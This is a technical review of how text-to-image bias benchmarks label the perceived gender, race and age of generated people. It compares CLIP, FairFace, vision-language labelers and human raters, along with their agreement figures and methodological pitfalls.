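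CLIP's gender labels look safer, but they aren't interchangeable with FairFace's. On pictures from FLUX.1-dev, the two sets of labels matched about 98% of the time. On pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, CLIP's labels were split almost evenly between men and women, while FairFace's were split roughly 59% to 41%. The 4.4% of pictures without a detected face are too few to explain the gap.

### Clothing and background

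Because CLIP uses the whole picture, its label may come from clothing or the setting instead of the face. Whether that is an error depends on what the label is meant to measure. Bansal and colleagues measure gender expression, so a label based on a dress is legitimate by their standard.

CLIP's gender labels can mislead when the prompt itself specifies what the person wears. ENTIGEN includes prompts such as "a photo of a person wearing a tie", and others that ask for suits, earrings or makeup. If CLIP labels everyone in makeup a woman and everyone in a suit a man, the results will match gender stereotypes perfectly, regardless of who appears in the images.

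ENTIGEN's own figures may reflect this. For DALL-E mini, CLIP's labels gave a difference score of 1.0, the maximum, across all eight objects. Human raters judged three of those objects (suits, scarves and makeup), and their labels gave 0.69, so they saw both men and women with at least one of the three. CLIP may instead have labeled the images that didn't fit the pattern "uncertain", which would have removed them from the score.

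Bianchi and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the background of a picture affects CLIP's labels. They generated pictures of household objects with and without the name of a continent in the prompt, then compared CLIP's vectors for the pictures. When the prompt didn't name a continent, 99% of front doors and 96% of kitchens were closest to the North American versions. CLIP's vectors therefore seem to carry information about place even when the prompt doesn't mention a person, so a race label might change if the same person stood in front of a different house.

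Such effects can arise more easily when a prompt asks for a person at work than when it asks for a portrait. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, women made up 16% of surgeons for "A portrait photo of a surgeon" and 83% for "A photo of a surgeon at work". The generator may have drawn more women for the second prompt, but surgical caps and masks also hide much of the face, so CLIP would have to rely more on other details.

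A researcher could test this by labeling each picture twice, once in full and once cropped to the face, and counting how many labels change. The papers by Bansal, Seshadri, Onoda and their colleagues don't report such a test. High agreement with human raters can't replace this test, because raters who see the full picture also see the clothes.

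## How do models that answer questions about images assign labels?

A researcher can tell a vision-language model that answers questions to label the surgeon in a picture and ignore the patient. CLIP can't follow such an instruction because it only measures how well a picture fits a sentence. The question-answering model also doesn't need to find a face first, which helps when the surgeon has turned away. But like CLIP, it processes the whole picture, so clothing and setting can still influence the label.

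### From a question to a category

In visual question answering (VQA), the benchmark's software sends the model a picture and a question, tells it what kind of answer to give, and converts the answer into a category.

The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can set it to always choose the most probable token, so the same picture and question should produce the same label each time.

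The main design choice is how much to restrict the model's answer. The table below uses the hypothetical example of a lawyer whose face could pass for White or Latino.

| Design | Question | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | "What race does the lawyer appear to be?" | "Mediterranean" |
| Fixed list | "Does the lawyer look White, Black, Asian or Latino?" | White |
| Separate yes/no questions | "Does the lawyer look White?", then the same for each other category | White 0.62, Latino 0.58, Black 0.02, Asian 0.01 |
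| List with a way out | "Does the lawyer look White, Black, Asian or Latino, or is it unknown?" | Unknown |

When the model answers in free text, someone has to decide whether "Mediterranean" counts as White, as Middle Eastern or as no label. Even gender needs care, because a program that searches the answer for "male" will also find it inside "female".

A fixed list of options avoids this problem, but it forces the model to choose one of them, as CLIP's descriptions do. Some models favor whichever option comes first, so a careful benchmark varies the order.

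Separate yes/no questions keep more of the model's uncertainty. The software reads the scores z that the model gives to the tokens "yes" and "no", and computes

P(yes) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

These probabilities don't have to add up to 1 across categories. Two can be high for a face that fits both categories. All of them can be low for a picture with nobody in it, so a benchmark can leave such pictures unlabeled. The method needs one question per category and access to the token scores, which some commercial services don't provide.

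The last design lets the model answer without choosing a label. Models differ a lot in how often they do this, which can greatly change a published score.

### BLIP-2, BLIP and LLaVA

When Cho and colleagues revised *DALL-Eval*, they replaced CLIP with BLIP-2, a vision-language model from 2023. They asked it "the person looks like a male or a female?" and searched the answer for either word. This wording worked best of the several they tried. They allowed only two genders, arguing that even people can't reliably judge a wide range of genders from appearance.

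On Adience, a set of unfiltered face photographs, BLIP-2 labeled gender correctly 82% of the time and CLIP 66%. On generated pictures, BLIP-2 matched a human expert 99.2% of the time. This rate is much higher partly because the expert skipped any picture in which the gender wasn't reasonably clear.

With BLIP-2 assigning the gender labels, minDALL-E had a mean absolute deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.36 for Stable Diffusion. minDALL-E also appeared less gender-biased in HEIM, which used CLIP to assign labels, so the result doesn't seem to be specific to CLIP. But both benchmarks forced a choice between two genders, so badly drawn people could have made the gender split look falsely balanced in either one.

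Cho and colleagues also used BLIP-2 to label clothing, with questions such as "Is the person wearing a suit?" According to its answers, 35% of the men and 19% of the women that Stable Diffusion generated wore suits when the prompt named a profession and a gender. A labeler that treated a suit as proof that the person was a man would therefore often be wrong, and researchers can look for this error by asking about clothes separately.

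In 2023, researchers used BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, in a method that needs no category labels. They asked it about the appearance of the person in each picture and kept the vector it computed instead of its answer. They grouped the vectors of pictures whose prompts named a gender and an ethnicity, then checked which group each picture of a profession was closest to. The most common match was a group in which 56% of the prompts included "man" and 29% included "White". This method avoids labeling a generated lawyer a White man, but a result such as "closest to group 4" is harder to turn into a score that readers understand.

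*OpenBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write the questions. For each caption, the language model proposes attributes that the image generator might fill in unevenly, each with a list of categories and a question. For "A picture of a doctor", it might propose gender, with the categories "male" and "female" and the question "What is the gender of the doctor?" It also checks whether the caption already answers the question.

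The language model handles each caption separately, so its proposals overlap. The software merges attributes that share at least 75% of their categories and keeps those proposed for at least 30 captions. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, then answers the questions about the generated pictures. It may answer "unknown", and D'Incà and colleagues exclude those answers from their statistics.

The proposed attributes can be unexpected, such as laptop brand, but the categories now come from a language model. If it proposes "young, middle-aged and old" without ages, LLaVA's labels determine where each age band begins.

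D'Incà and colleagues picked LLaVA after comparing eleven models' labels with the FairFace classifier's on images generated by Stable Diffusion XL. The table shows how often four of these models gave the same label as FairFace when the prompts came from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

| Model | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (large version) | 91.4% | 59.0% | 36.0% |
| BLIP-2 | 90.6% | 62.9% | 37.8% |
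| mPLUG | 93.0% | 61.4% | 21.5% |
| LLaVA 1.5, 13B | 92.8% | 72.3% | 55.9% |

These models label gender about equally well, but the choice of model matters for race. mPLUG was among the best for gender and the worst for race, so a model's results on one attribute don't show how well it labels the others. Even LLaVA's race labels differed from FairFace's on 44% of the pictures. FairFace has low accuracy for Latino and Southeast Asian faces, so some of these differences must be its mistakes, but the comparison doesn't show which.

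A second check compared LLaVA's labels with those from the nearest-average method that Bianchi and colleagues used, again with CLIP and the Chicago Face Dataset. The labels matched 98% of the time for gender and 78% for race. This measures only how often LLaVA's labels match those based on CLIP's comparison of the generated people with the dataset's photographs, although D'Incà and colleagues present it as a test of self-identified attributes.

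D'Incà and colleagues also compared their gender scores for 36 professions with those Gandikota and colleagues published, on a scale from 0 (balanced) to 1 (all one gender). They describe the agreement as high, with an average gap of 0.20, which seems generous on a scale that only runs to 1. The scores were close for nurses (0.94 and 0.99) but far apart for doctors (0.23 and 0.78) and cooks (0.00 and 0.82), so a benchmark user would reach opposite conclusions about cooks from the two sources.

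### BiasIG's fine-tuned labeler

For demographic labeling in BiasIG, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Mini-InternVL 1.5, an open, general-purpose model with about four billion parameters, on FairFace's photographs. The model's small size is useful because evaluating each generator requires labeling 376,320 pictures, eight for each of 47,040 prompts. With three questions per picture, that comes to more than 1.1 million answers.

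The model answers questions about sex, race and age one after another, and the software accepts only answers in the expected form. If the model answers "unknown" or doesn't detect a valid subject, the software clears the conversation history and tries again. It discards the picture if the model keeps failing.

The need to clear the history suggests that earlier answers otherwise stay in the conversation. If so, the three labels aren't independent, because an answer of "female" could influence the model's later answers about race or age. Asking each question in a new conversation would prevent this, but the model would have to process every picture three times.

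Fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of BiasIG's labeler on generated pictures from 85.5% to 97.9%. The labeler also learned FairFace's perceived-race labels during fine-tuning, so its agreement with the FairFace classifier isn't independent confirmation.

BiasIG also lacks three of FairFace's race categories, and its labels for generated people who resemble those groups depend on how the fine-tuning treated photographs of those groups. BiasIG's race figures therefore seem most trustworthy for people who clearly fit one of its four categories.

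Because the labeler records several attributes for each picture, its labels can show whether specifying one attribute in the prompt changes another. When Luo and colleagues prompted SDXL Turbo for a tennis player, the labeler marked 51% of the people as women. Adding "South Asian" to the prompt cut this to 22%, and adding "East Asian" cut it to 35%. This comparison is valid only if gender labels are equally accurate for each race, which wasn't true of the FairFace classifier. BiasIG's labeler matched its human annotators on sex for every test picture, so labeling errors probably don't explain most of the drop.

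Some BiasIG prompts ask for two people, such as a husband and wife, and specify who stands on the left, which lets a labeler match each person to a role. Luo and colleagues still describe their automatic labels as an approximation of expert judgment when a picture is ambiguous or shows several people.

### IMPLICIT-Bench's prompt triplets

Both *OpenBias* and BiasIG ask which group a person seems to belong to. *IMPLICIT-Bench* instead asks which side of a particular stereotype a picture shows. Dai, Liu and colleagues started from pairs of sentences in two datasets of human-written stereotypes, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. A language model turned each pair into three prompts for the same scene:

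- **Neutral:** "A mover helping with relocation"
- **Stereotype:** "A man mover helping with relocation"
- **Anti-stereotype:** "A woman mover helping with relocation"

The neutral prompt shows what the generator draws by default. The other two prompts show whether it follows a request that matches the default as reliably as one that differs from it.

Dai and colleagues generated three pictures per prompt for 4,705 candidate triplets with Qwen-Image, an open image generator. Two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly each picture showed the stereotype. The ratings gave each neutral picture a lean:

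lean = |n − a| − |n − s|

Here n, s and a are the ratings of the neutral, stereotype and anti-stereotype pictures. For example, ratings of 4, 5 and 1 give a lean of 3 − 1 = 2. A positive lean means the neutral picture is closer to the stereotype. The benchmark keeps the 1,831 triplets that at least one of the two models gave a positive average lean.

Its stereotype rates therefore describe scenes chosen because Qwen-Image had a stereotyped default. By Qwen3-VL's ratings, only about a third of all candidates leaned toward the stereotype. Some triplets also passed the selection by chance. In a sample of the kept triplets, 87% leaned toward the stereotype on the original pictures, but 61% did on newly generated ones. Among rejected triplets, 9% did on new pictures, so most of the selected defaults seem real.

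To get the labels, Dai and colleagues asked the model a separate question that doesn't mention stereotypes or reveal which prompt produced the picture. The model chooses which of two descriptions "better matches what the image shows about" the subject. Options A and B are the two attributes, such as "man" and "woman", and the software varies their order so that the stereotypical one is option A about half the time. Option C means that the picture shows neither or doesn't allow a judgment. The model replies with a letter and one short reason.

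Option C covers both pictures that clearly show a person who fits neither description and pictures that don't show enough to decide. The count of C answers combines the two, although the first kind is informative about the generator and the second reflects a limit of the picture or the labeler.

### Two labelers, the same pictures

Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4, a commercial model from OpenAI, both answered this question for every picture. The table gives the percentage of pictures that received each label.

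| Prompt | Stereotype, by Qwen3-VL | Stereotype, by GPT-5.4 | Anti-stereotype, by Qwen3-VL | Anti-stereotype, by GPT-5.4 | Neither, by Qwen3-VL | Neither, by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52.5 | 37.0 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
| Stereotype | 72.0 | 54.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 25.3 | 44.6 |
| Anti-stereotype | 16.7 | 8.8 | 48.1 | 40.5 | 35.2 | 50.7 |

On the same neutral pictures, the stereotype rate is 52.5% with one labeler and 37.0% with the other. A reader who found the two figures in separate papers might conclude that the 37.0% came from a much less biased generator.

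However, across all three kinds of prompt, the labelers agreed on 77% of the pictures and chose opposite attributes for only 0.8%. In 86% of their disagreements, Qwen3-VL chose an attribute and GPT-5.4 chose "neither". The full confusion matrix gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.64, but kappa alone doesn't show that most disagreements are of this kind.

The gap almost disappears when "neither" answers are excluded. Among the neutral pictures to which each labeler assigned an attribute, the stereotypical attribute's share is 91% for both. Both sets of labels show the generator leaning the same way, but the labelers differ in how much evidence they require to assign an attribute.

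Qwen3-VL also helped choose the triplets, using the same pictures, which could have inflated its stereotype rate. This is probably not the main cause of the gap, because GPT-5.4 answers "neither" more often than Qwen3-VL by similar amounts for all three types of prompt (19 percentage points for stereotype, 16 for anti-stereotype and 18 for neutral).

The benchmark's main finding holds whether Qwen3-VL or GPT-5.4 assigns the labels. For triplets in which all three neutral pictures showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of stereotype requests but only 54% of anti-stereotype requests, based on Qwen3-VL's labels. With GPT-5.4's labels, the rates are 97% and 59%. Across all triplets, the gap between the two kinds of request is 24 percentage points with Qwen3-VL and 14 with GPT-5.4, so its size is less certain than its direction.

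The same model may not always give a picture the same label. Dai and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL on their own hardware and through an online service, and the labels matched for 96% of 450 pictures. A company can also withdraw the version of a commercial model that produced a published score.

### Attributes that pictures don't show

A low stereotype rate is evidence of low bias only if the labeler could have detected the stereotype. Dai and colleagues test this by measuring how often the stereotype and anti-stereotype requests both succeed with the same random seed, and how often the labeler answers "neither" for neutral pictures. The next table gives the results in percent.

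| Stereotype type | Both succeed, Qwen3-VL | Both succeed, GPT-5.4 | Neither, Qwen3-VL | Neither, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53 | 44 | 27 | 44 |
| Age | 57 | 49 | 39 | 51 |
| Race-color | 44 | 18 | 50 | 77 |
| Profession | 41 | 32 | 34 | 56 |
| Physical appearance | 36 | 41 | 38 | 41 |
| Race | 35 | 27 | 52 | 67 |
| Religion | 20 | 15 | 55 | 69 |
| Socioeconomic status | 12 | 5 | 72 | 83 |
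| Disability | 6 | 4 | 87 | 96 |
| Sexual orientation | 8 | 5 | 91 | 95 |
| Nationality | 7 | 4 | 86 | 93 |

The last four types fail both checks with both labelers. Someone with autism at a birthday party, for example, may look like anyone else there. Dai and colleagues keep the 151 triplets of these types but warn against taking a low rate as evidence that a generator avoids the stereotype. Few benchmarks test whether their labeler can detect the attribute at all, and others could easily copy this test.

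The first check tests the generator as well as the labeler. If Qwen-Image draws a man when the prompt asks for a woman mover, the anti-stereotype request fails even if the labeler labeled the picture correctly. So the 53% for gender doesn't mean that models can tell women from men only about half the time.

The type names can mislead too, because they come from the source datasets. One "gender" triplet contrasts wealthy and homeless gentlemen, and one "race" triplet contrasts impoverished and wealthy Eritreans. The labeler identifies wealth in these pictures rather than gender or race, so the table's rows don't measure how well it labels perceived gender or race.

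### What the human study checked

Twelve student volunteers from the research group looked at 100 randomly chosen triplets. When asked whether each association was a real social stereotype, they answered "yes" 76% of the time and "no" 7%. They then rated the three pictures in each triplet on the same 0 to 5 scale the models used, in random order and without knowing which prompt had produced each one. Their average ratings were 3.78 for stereotype pictures, 3.17 for neutral ones and 1.60 for anti-stereotype ones.

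The raters' average for each picture correlated at 0.76 with Qwen3-VL's rating and 0.78 with Gemma-4's, while pairs of raters correlated at only 0.65. An average of twelve raters contains less noise than any single rater and is easier to match, so the higher correlations don't show that the models were better judges than the people.

When the picture had to show race, gender, profession or age, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 both correlated with the raters at 0.84. For other types of content, the correlations were 0.51 for Qwen3-VL and 0.60 for Gemma-4, and the raters also agreed less with one another.

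One error involved an anti-stereotype prompt for a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. The raters gave the picture an average of 0.42, but both models gave it 4, apparently because they treated the trophies as masculine. Another error involved a racial stereotype, in a picture generated from a neutral prompt about someone driving a golf cart at a resort. The raters gave the picture 4.25, but Qwen3-VL gave it 0.

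Ratings on a scale also depend on which model assigns them. On 297 triplets, Qwen3-VL rated Qwen-Image's neutral pictures 3.22 on average, while InternVL3, which was not used to build the benchmark, rated the same pictures 1.65. The two models still ranked four generators in nearly the same order. A benchmark can probably use such a scale to compare generators if it keeps the same rating model throughout, but the score itself means little apart from the model that assigned it.

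The study compared people and models on the 0 to 5 ratings, but the volunteers never answered the A, B or "neither" question, so it doesn't show whether Qwen3-VL's 52.5% or GPT-5.4's 37.0% is closer to what people would perceive. Having a few raters answer that question for a sample of neutral pictures would help more than adding another automatic labeler.

### Asking only whether the person is a man

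The narrowest design checks for only one category. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested commercial generators with 75 prompts, each for a different profession. The scoring tool came from Aymara, where Contreras works. It normally checks whether an AI system has broken a safety policy, so Contreras gave it the policy "Do not generate images in which the person performing the job is a man."

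The tool returns a pass or fail, a confidence value and an explanation. A picture of a man fails, and any other picture passes, including one of a woman, a person of unclear gender or an empty office.

By this measure, men appeared in 93.0% of the pictures for stereotypically male professions, 68.3% for professions without a strong stereotype and 22.5% for stereotypically female ones. The tool didn't label the other 77.5% of pictures in the last group as showing a man, but some may not show a woman either.

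One human rater checked 140 pictures and agreed with the tool on 135 (kappa 0.92). Most disagreements involved unclear pictures, such as those with an obscured face, where the rater was more willing than the tool to infer a gender. If the rater usually inferred a man, the tool slightly undercounts men. Unclear pictures also make male-dominated jobs look more balanced, because a welder behind a mask can count as "not a man". This error is far too small to explain the difference between 93.0% and 22.5%, but it could change the ranking of generators with close scores.

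The rankings are uncertain because each generator made only one picture per prompt, or 25 for each kind of profession. The overall shares are also easy to misread. Runway's Gen-4 drew men for 96% of the stereotypically male professions and 4% of the stereotypically female ones, yet its overall share of men looks nearly balanced at 46.7%, the lowest of any generator tested. Contreras also reports the three groups of professions separately and uses them in his fairness score, so the pooled figure doesn't hide this difference.

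A yes/no question about men is simple to check by hand and avoids any claim about whether a person is non-binary. Adding a second question about women would keep the check fairly simple and show how many pictures fit neither description.

### Refusals to label

Commercial models may decline to name a person's race or gender, and most commercial face-analysis services had already withdrawn race labels when Kärkkäinen and Joo surveyed them. But in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, GPT-5.4 gave a usable answer to all 16,479 labeling requests, including those about race and religion. The refusals came from an image generator, Google's Nano Banana 2, which returned no picture for 21% of the neutral requests and 44% of those in the race category.

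That result covers one commercial labeler, GPT-5.4, and one wording of the question. The wording allowed "neither" as a valid answer, so GPT-5.4 could avoid labeling someone Black or White.

The recoverability figures are weak evidence that this happened. GPT-5.4 answered "neither" more often than Qwen3-VL for every type of stereotype, and the gap was largest for race-color, at 27 percentage points. In the published examples of this type, the labeler has to choose between "Black person" and "White person". But the gap for profession was 22 points, so general caution probably explains much of the difference.

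The question's wording may also lead a model to answer "neither" even when a person's appearance is clear. For the sprinter, the question is what the picture shows about "fast and athletic", with two races offered as answers. A model could reasonably treat this as a question about whether athletic ability belongs to a race. A plainer question, such as "Does the person look Black, White or neither?", would remove that ambiguity.

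The short reasons given with the answers could help tell these explanations apart. Someone could read a few hundred of GPT-5.4's reasons for "neither" and count how often the reason was that the person was hard to see and how often it was that race shouldn't be judged from a picture.

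## What do human raters contribute, and how is the accuracy of automatic labels checked?

Having people label every picture in a benchmark can get expensive. Wan and Chang (2024) paid raters $0.10 per image in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*. At that rate, three raters for each of the 376,320 pictures that BiasIG needs per generator would cost about $113,000. Researchers therefore mostly use human labels in smaller studies, or to check an automatic labeler on a sample.

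### How people label the pictures

*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) bases its main results on human labels. Naik and Nushi studied DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion. For each neutral prompt, they took the first 50 pictures that contained people and showed each one to three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid an average of $12 an hour. The workers reported whether the picture showed a human, a cartoon or nobody, then chose a gender, one of FairFace's seven races and one of four age groups. For prompts that named a gender, race or age, Naik and Nushi used the FairFace classifier to label 250 pictures per prompt.

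If at least two of the three workers agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, Naik and Nushi marked the picture "unclear" and left it out.

This majority rule is less strict than it sounds. If three raters guess at random among K equally likely categories, the chance that at least two of them agree is

1 − (K − 1)(K − 2) / K²

If three raters each pick a category at random, at least two of them will agree 39% of the time with seven categories and 63% of the time with four. Three raters who must choose between "man" and "woman" always produce a majority, even for a blurred figure seen from behind. A majority label therefore means little unless the researchers also report how often raters agreed and let them decline to choose.

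Wan and Chang did both. Three raters judged whether each person showed "feminine" or "masculine" traits, or chose "cannot identify".

*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure for video. Three annotators first checked whether each video showed a recognizable person and matched its prompt. They then chose the person's perceived gender and race, with "Other" and "Can't answer" as alternatives. These two options separate people who fit none of the categories from people who are hard to see, unlike the single "neither" option in *IMPLICIT-Bench*.

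Both studies report Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to three or more raters. It uses the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over all the pictures. Wan and Chang report values from 0.88 to 0.92. If raters label half of the people as women, half of the pairs would agree by chance, so a kappa of 0.9 means that 95% of pairs agree. With three raters, a single dissenter makes two of the three pairs disagree, so the raters split on about one person in 13.

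Sun and colleagues report a kappa of 1 for gender and 0.83 for race, but on only 30 videos. Raters who agree on all 30 videos could still disagree on up to 10% of a larger set.

Training raters can raise agreement, but it also affects what their labels mean. Before they started, the workers in Naik and Nushi's study saw 37 example faces with labels from the FairFace dataset. The examples clarified the categories and probably made the workers' answers more consistent. The workers also learned FairFace's conventions from them, so some of their later agreement with the FairFace classifier comes from this training.

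### Whether raters' backgrounds matter

Raters can agree because they share the same assumptions. All of Wan and Chang's raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and people elsewhere might label some of the faces differently.

There is little evidence on whether raters' backgrounds affect the gender and race labels they assign. For skin tone, Schumann and colleagues found consistent differences between raters from different regions, but choosing a shade is a different task from choosing a racial category. Of the ten annotators who checked BiasIG's labels, three were Chinese, two Black, two White, and one each Latino, Malaysian and Indian. This mix probably makes the combined labels less dependent on one culture's view, but one to three people per group is too few to separate the effect of a background from an individual annotator's habits. A proper test would show the same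 pictures to large groups of raters in several countries and compare the share of pictures to which each group assigns each label.

There is better evidence that agreement depends on the category. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to identify the race of faces. The participants recognized White, Black and Asian faces 89–97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. Wei and colleagues conclude that these groups are hard to tell apart by sight, whether a person or a model does the labeling. Chen and colleagues had the same trouble with Latino and Middle Eastern faces when they built HoloFair.

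High accuracy on Latino or Middle Eastern faces may therefore show only that a labeler has learned the habits of one group of raters.

### One CEO and one assistant

Pictures of two people are harder to label because each person needs a separate label and must be matched to the right role in the prompt. Wan and Chang tested DALL-E 3 on such pictures, with prompts like "one CEO on the left and one assistant on the right". They paired each of 20 occupations stereotyped as male with each of 20 stereotyped as female, in both orders, for 800 prompts.

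Their stereotype score gives +1 to each person whose perceived gender matches the stereotype for the job and −1 to everyone else, then averages these values and multiplies by 100. Read literally, this also gives −1 to anyone whose gender the raters couldn't identify. The table shows the results from human labels.

| Occupations | One person per picture | Two people per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped as female | 50.0 | 45.0 |
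| Stereotyped as male | −30.0 | 49.7 |
| All | 10.0 | 47.4 |

The change comes from the jobs stereotyped as male. When DALL-E 3 drew one person at a time in these jobs, 65% were women. When it drew them beside someone in a job stereotyped as female, 25% were women. For example, all three single pictures of a construction worker showed a woman, while 85% of the construction workers in pairs were men. Three pictures are too few to judge one occupation, but the difference across all 20 occupations is too large to be chance. A benchmark that uses only portraits of one person would miss this difference.

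Wan and Chang found a smaller effect for rank within an organization. Pairs such as an accounting manager and an accounting assistant scored 19.0, compared with 4.6 when DALL-E 3 generated each person alone.

They then checked whether the FairFace classifier or BLIP could replace the raters. They asked BLIP for the gender of the person "on the left" or "on the right". The next table gives Cohen's kappa between each automatic labeler and the human labels.

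| Labeler | One person per picture | Two people per picture |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| FairFace | 0.83 | 0.89 |

BLIP's labels agreed well with human labels on single portraits but agreed barely more often than chance on pairs, possibly because it ignored position and gave the same answer for both people. In a picture of a man and a woman, that answer would be right for one and wrong for the other. Newer models can probably label pairs better, but their accuracy on portraits doesn't prove it. Luo and colleagues had their annotators label only the main person in each test picture, so the 97.9% accuracy of BiasIG's labeler doesn't directly apply to prompts that ask for two people.

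Luo and colleagues avoided face classifiers partly because the classifiers can't tell the subject from other people. FairFace's result weakens that reason, since each person can be identified by position when the prompt specifies who stands where. Position wouldn't help identify a surgeon in a crowded operating room. FairFace's lower kappa on single portraits may be due to chance, since that test seems to have used only about 120 pictures.

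### Human labels or the prompt as the reference

Researchers measure the accuracy of automatic labels by comparing them with a reference. The reference can be the labels people give to a sample of the pictures, or an attribute named in the prompt. If the prompt is "a photo of a Black woman", for example, any race label except "Black" counts as an error.

Prompts that name a demographic group can easily produce many faces from groups that a generator rarely draws by default. Naik and Nushi couldn't tell how well FairFace labeled people who looked under 18, over 60, or neither Black nor White, because their neutral prompts produced too few of them.

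But the generator doesn't always follow the prompt. FairFace labeled 60% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a male administrative assistant" as women, and 24% of those of "a female police officer" as men. If the prompt were treated as the correct label, FairFace's accuracy on the first set would be 40%. FairFace is usually reliable for gender, so the mismatches more likely come from the generator.

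Race labels are harder to check. For the prompt "a Middle Eastern special ed teacher", FairFace labeled 17% of the people White and 21% Indian. Stable Diffusion may have generated White and Indian people, or FairFace may have mislabeled Middle Eastern faces, as it often does with real photographs. Only a separate check, such as one by human raters, could show which happened.

The second weakness is that naming a group tends to produce clear-cut examples of it. A prompt for "an Indian woman" pushes the picture toward features associated with those words in captions. A prompt for "a nurse" names no demographic group, so more of the faces may fall between categories, where a labeler is most likely to be wrong.

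These weaknesses distort the result in opposite directions. Suppose a labeler matches human labels on 95% of clear faces and 60% of ambiguous ones, and a fifth of the faces from neutral prompts are ambiguous.

| Test | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompt as reference, clear faces, generator always obeys | 95% |
| Prompt as reference, clear faces, generator disobeys for 1 picture in 20 | about 90% |
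| Human labels on pictures from neutral prompts | 88% |

The last figure is the one a benchmark needs, since it describes the pictures that the labeler will actually label.

Human labels solve the first problem but not always the second. Researchers often balance the test set so that each group has enough faces, and the easiest way is to name the groups in the prompts. Luo and colleagues balanced their 1,000 test pictures by race, sex and age, so they probably named the groups in their prompts. Their annotators would have caught pictures that didn't match the prompt, but the set could still contain fewer ambiguous faces than neutral prompts produce. Lyu and colleagues had people label 6,000 pictures generated from neutral prompts, which makes theirs a more realistic test, though only for gender.

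The two references work best together. Human labels on a random sample from the neutral prompts measure the automatic labeler's accuracy in normal use. But if only 2% of that sample looks Latino, 1,000 pictures contain about 20 Latino faces, too few for a useful accuracy figure. Prompts that name the group can supply more, provided that people confirm what the pictures show.

### Why CLIP's race accuracy ranges from 71% to 95%

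Published accuracy figures for the same labeler can differ by more than 20 percentage points. The table compares four tests on generated people.

| Test | Reference | Test set | Race categories | CLIP | FairFace | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | ten annotators | 1,000 pictures | White, Black, East Asian, South Asian | 71.4% | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | human labels | 518 pictures | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Others | – | 90.9% | – |
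| *Embedding Arithmetic* | prompt | about 1,200 portraits | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern | 84.8% | 92.8% | 88.4% |
| *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering* | prompt | 1,832 faces from group pictures | White, Black, Asian, Indian | 95.3% | 95.7% | 87.7% |

Sambandham and Schön ran the last two tests to choose a labeler for their work on making generators more diverse. For the first, in *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), they used FLUX.1-dev to generate 100 portraits for each combination of six races and two genders, cropped the faces, and gave them to the three labelers. FairFace often labeled the Hispanic and Middle Eastern portraits Indian, so the researchers dropped both categories from their later measurements.

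The second test, in Sambandham and Schön's *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), used groups of two to four people. Each prompt gave everyone in the picture the same race and gender, as in "a group of three Black women", so every face had the same expected label and nobody had to match faces to descriptions. Sambandham and Schön kept only the pictures in which a detector found the right number of faces.

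CLIP's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 95.3% between these two tests, but the second test dropped the Hispanic and Middle Eastern categories, which could explain the whole increase. The six races were equally common in the first test. If all of CLIP's errors had been on the Hispanic and Middle Eastern portraits, it would have correctly labeled 54% of those and all of the others. Dropping the two categories would then have raised its accuracy to 100% without any improvement in CLIP.

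Results on real photographs also suggest that labeling accuracy depends on which categories are available. Onoda and colleagues found that CLIP labeled 42% of White faces as Latino, an error that is impossible when "Latino" is not an option.

Luo and colleagues also used four races, nearly the same four, so the category set doesn't explain their figure of 71.4%. The gender results are a better clue because all of these tests used the same two gender categories.

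| Test | CLIP | FairFace | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 87.2% | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | – | 92.1% | – |
| *Embedding Arithmetic* | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |
| *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering* | 99.9% | 99.7% | 92.7% |

CLIP made almost no gender errors in the tests by Sambandham and Schön, but it mislabeled about one picture in eight in the test by Luo and colleagues. Either Luo and colleagues' pictures were harder to label or their way of using CLIP worked less well. They may have given CLIP whole pictures, while the other two tests used cropped faces. They may also have used a different version of CLIP or less effective descriptions. For example, "South Asian" might match a picture less well than "Indian". Because the tests differ in several ways, nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

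The choice of reference probably doesn't fully explain the difference in accuracy. When the prompt is the reference, images that don't match their prompts lower the measured accuracy, yet the tests that used the prompt gave the higher figures. If the reference matters here, it is probably because the prompts produced faces that were easy to classify.

CLIP may also have had an unfair advantage in Sambandham and Schön's tests, because both generators, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, use CLIP to process prompts. In *Embedding Arithmetic*, Sambandham and Schön avoided CLIP for a similar reason when they measured whether pictures still matched their prompts. The advantage doesn't seem large, because CLIP was the least accurate of the three at labeling race in that paper.

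FairFace's figures vary less, from 90.9% to 95.7%. Its lead over CLIP in the last test is about seven faces out of 1,832, too few to show which labels race better.

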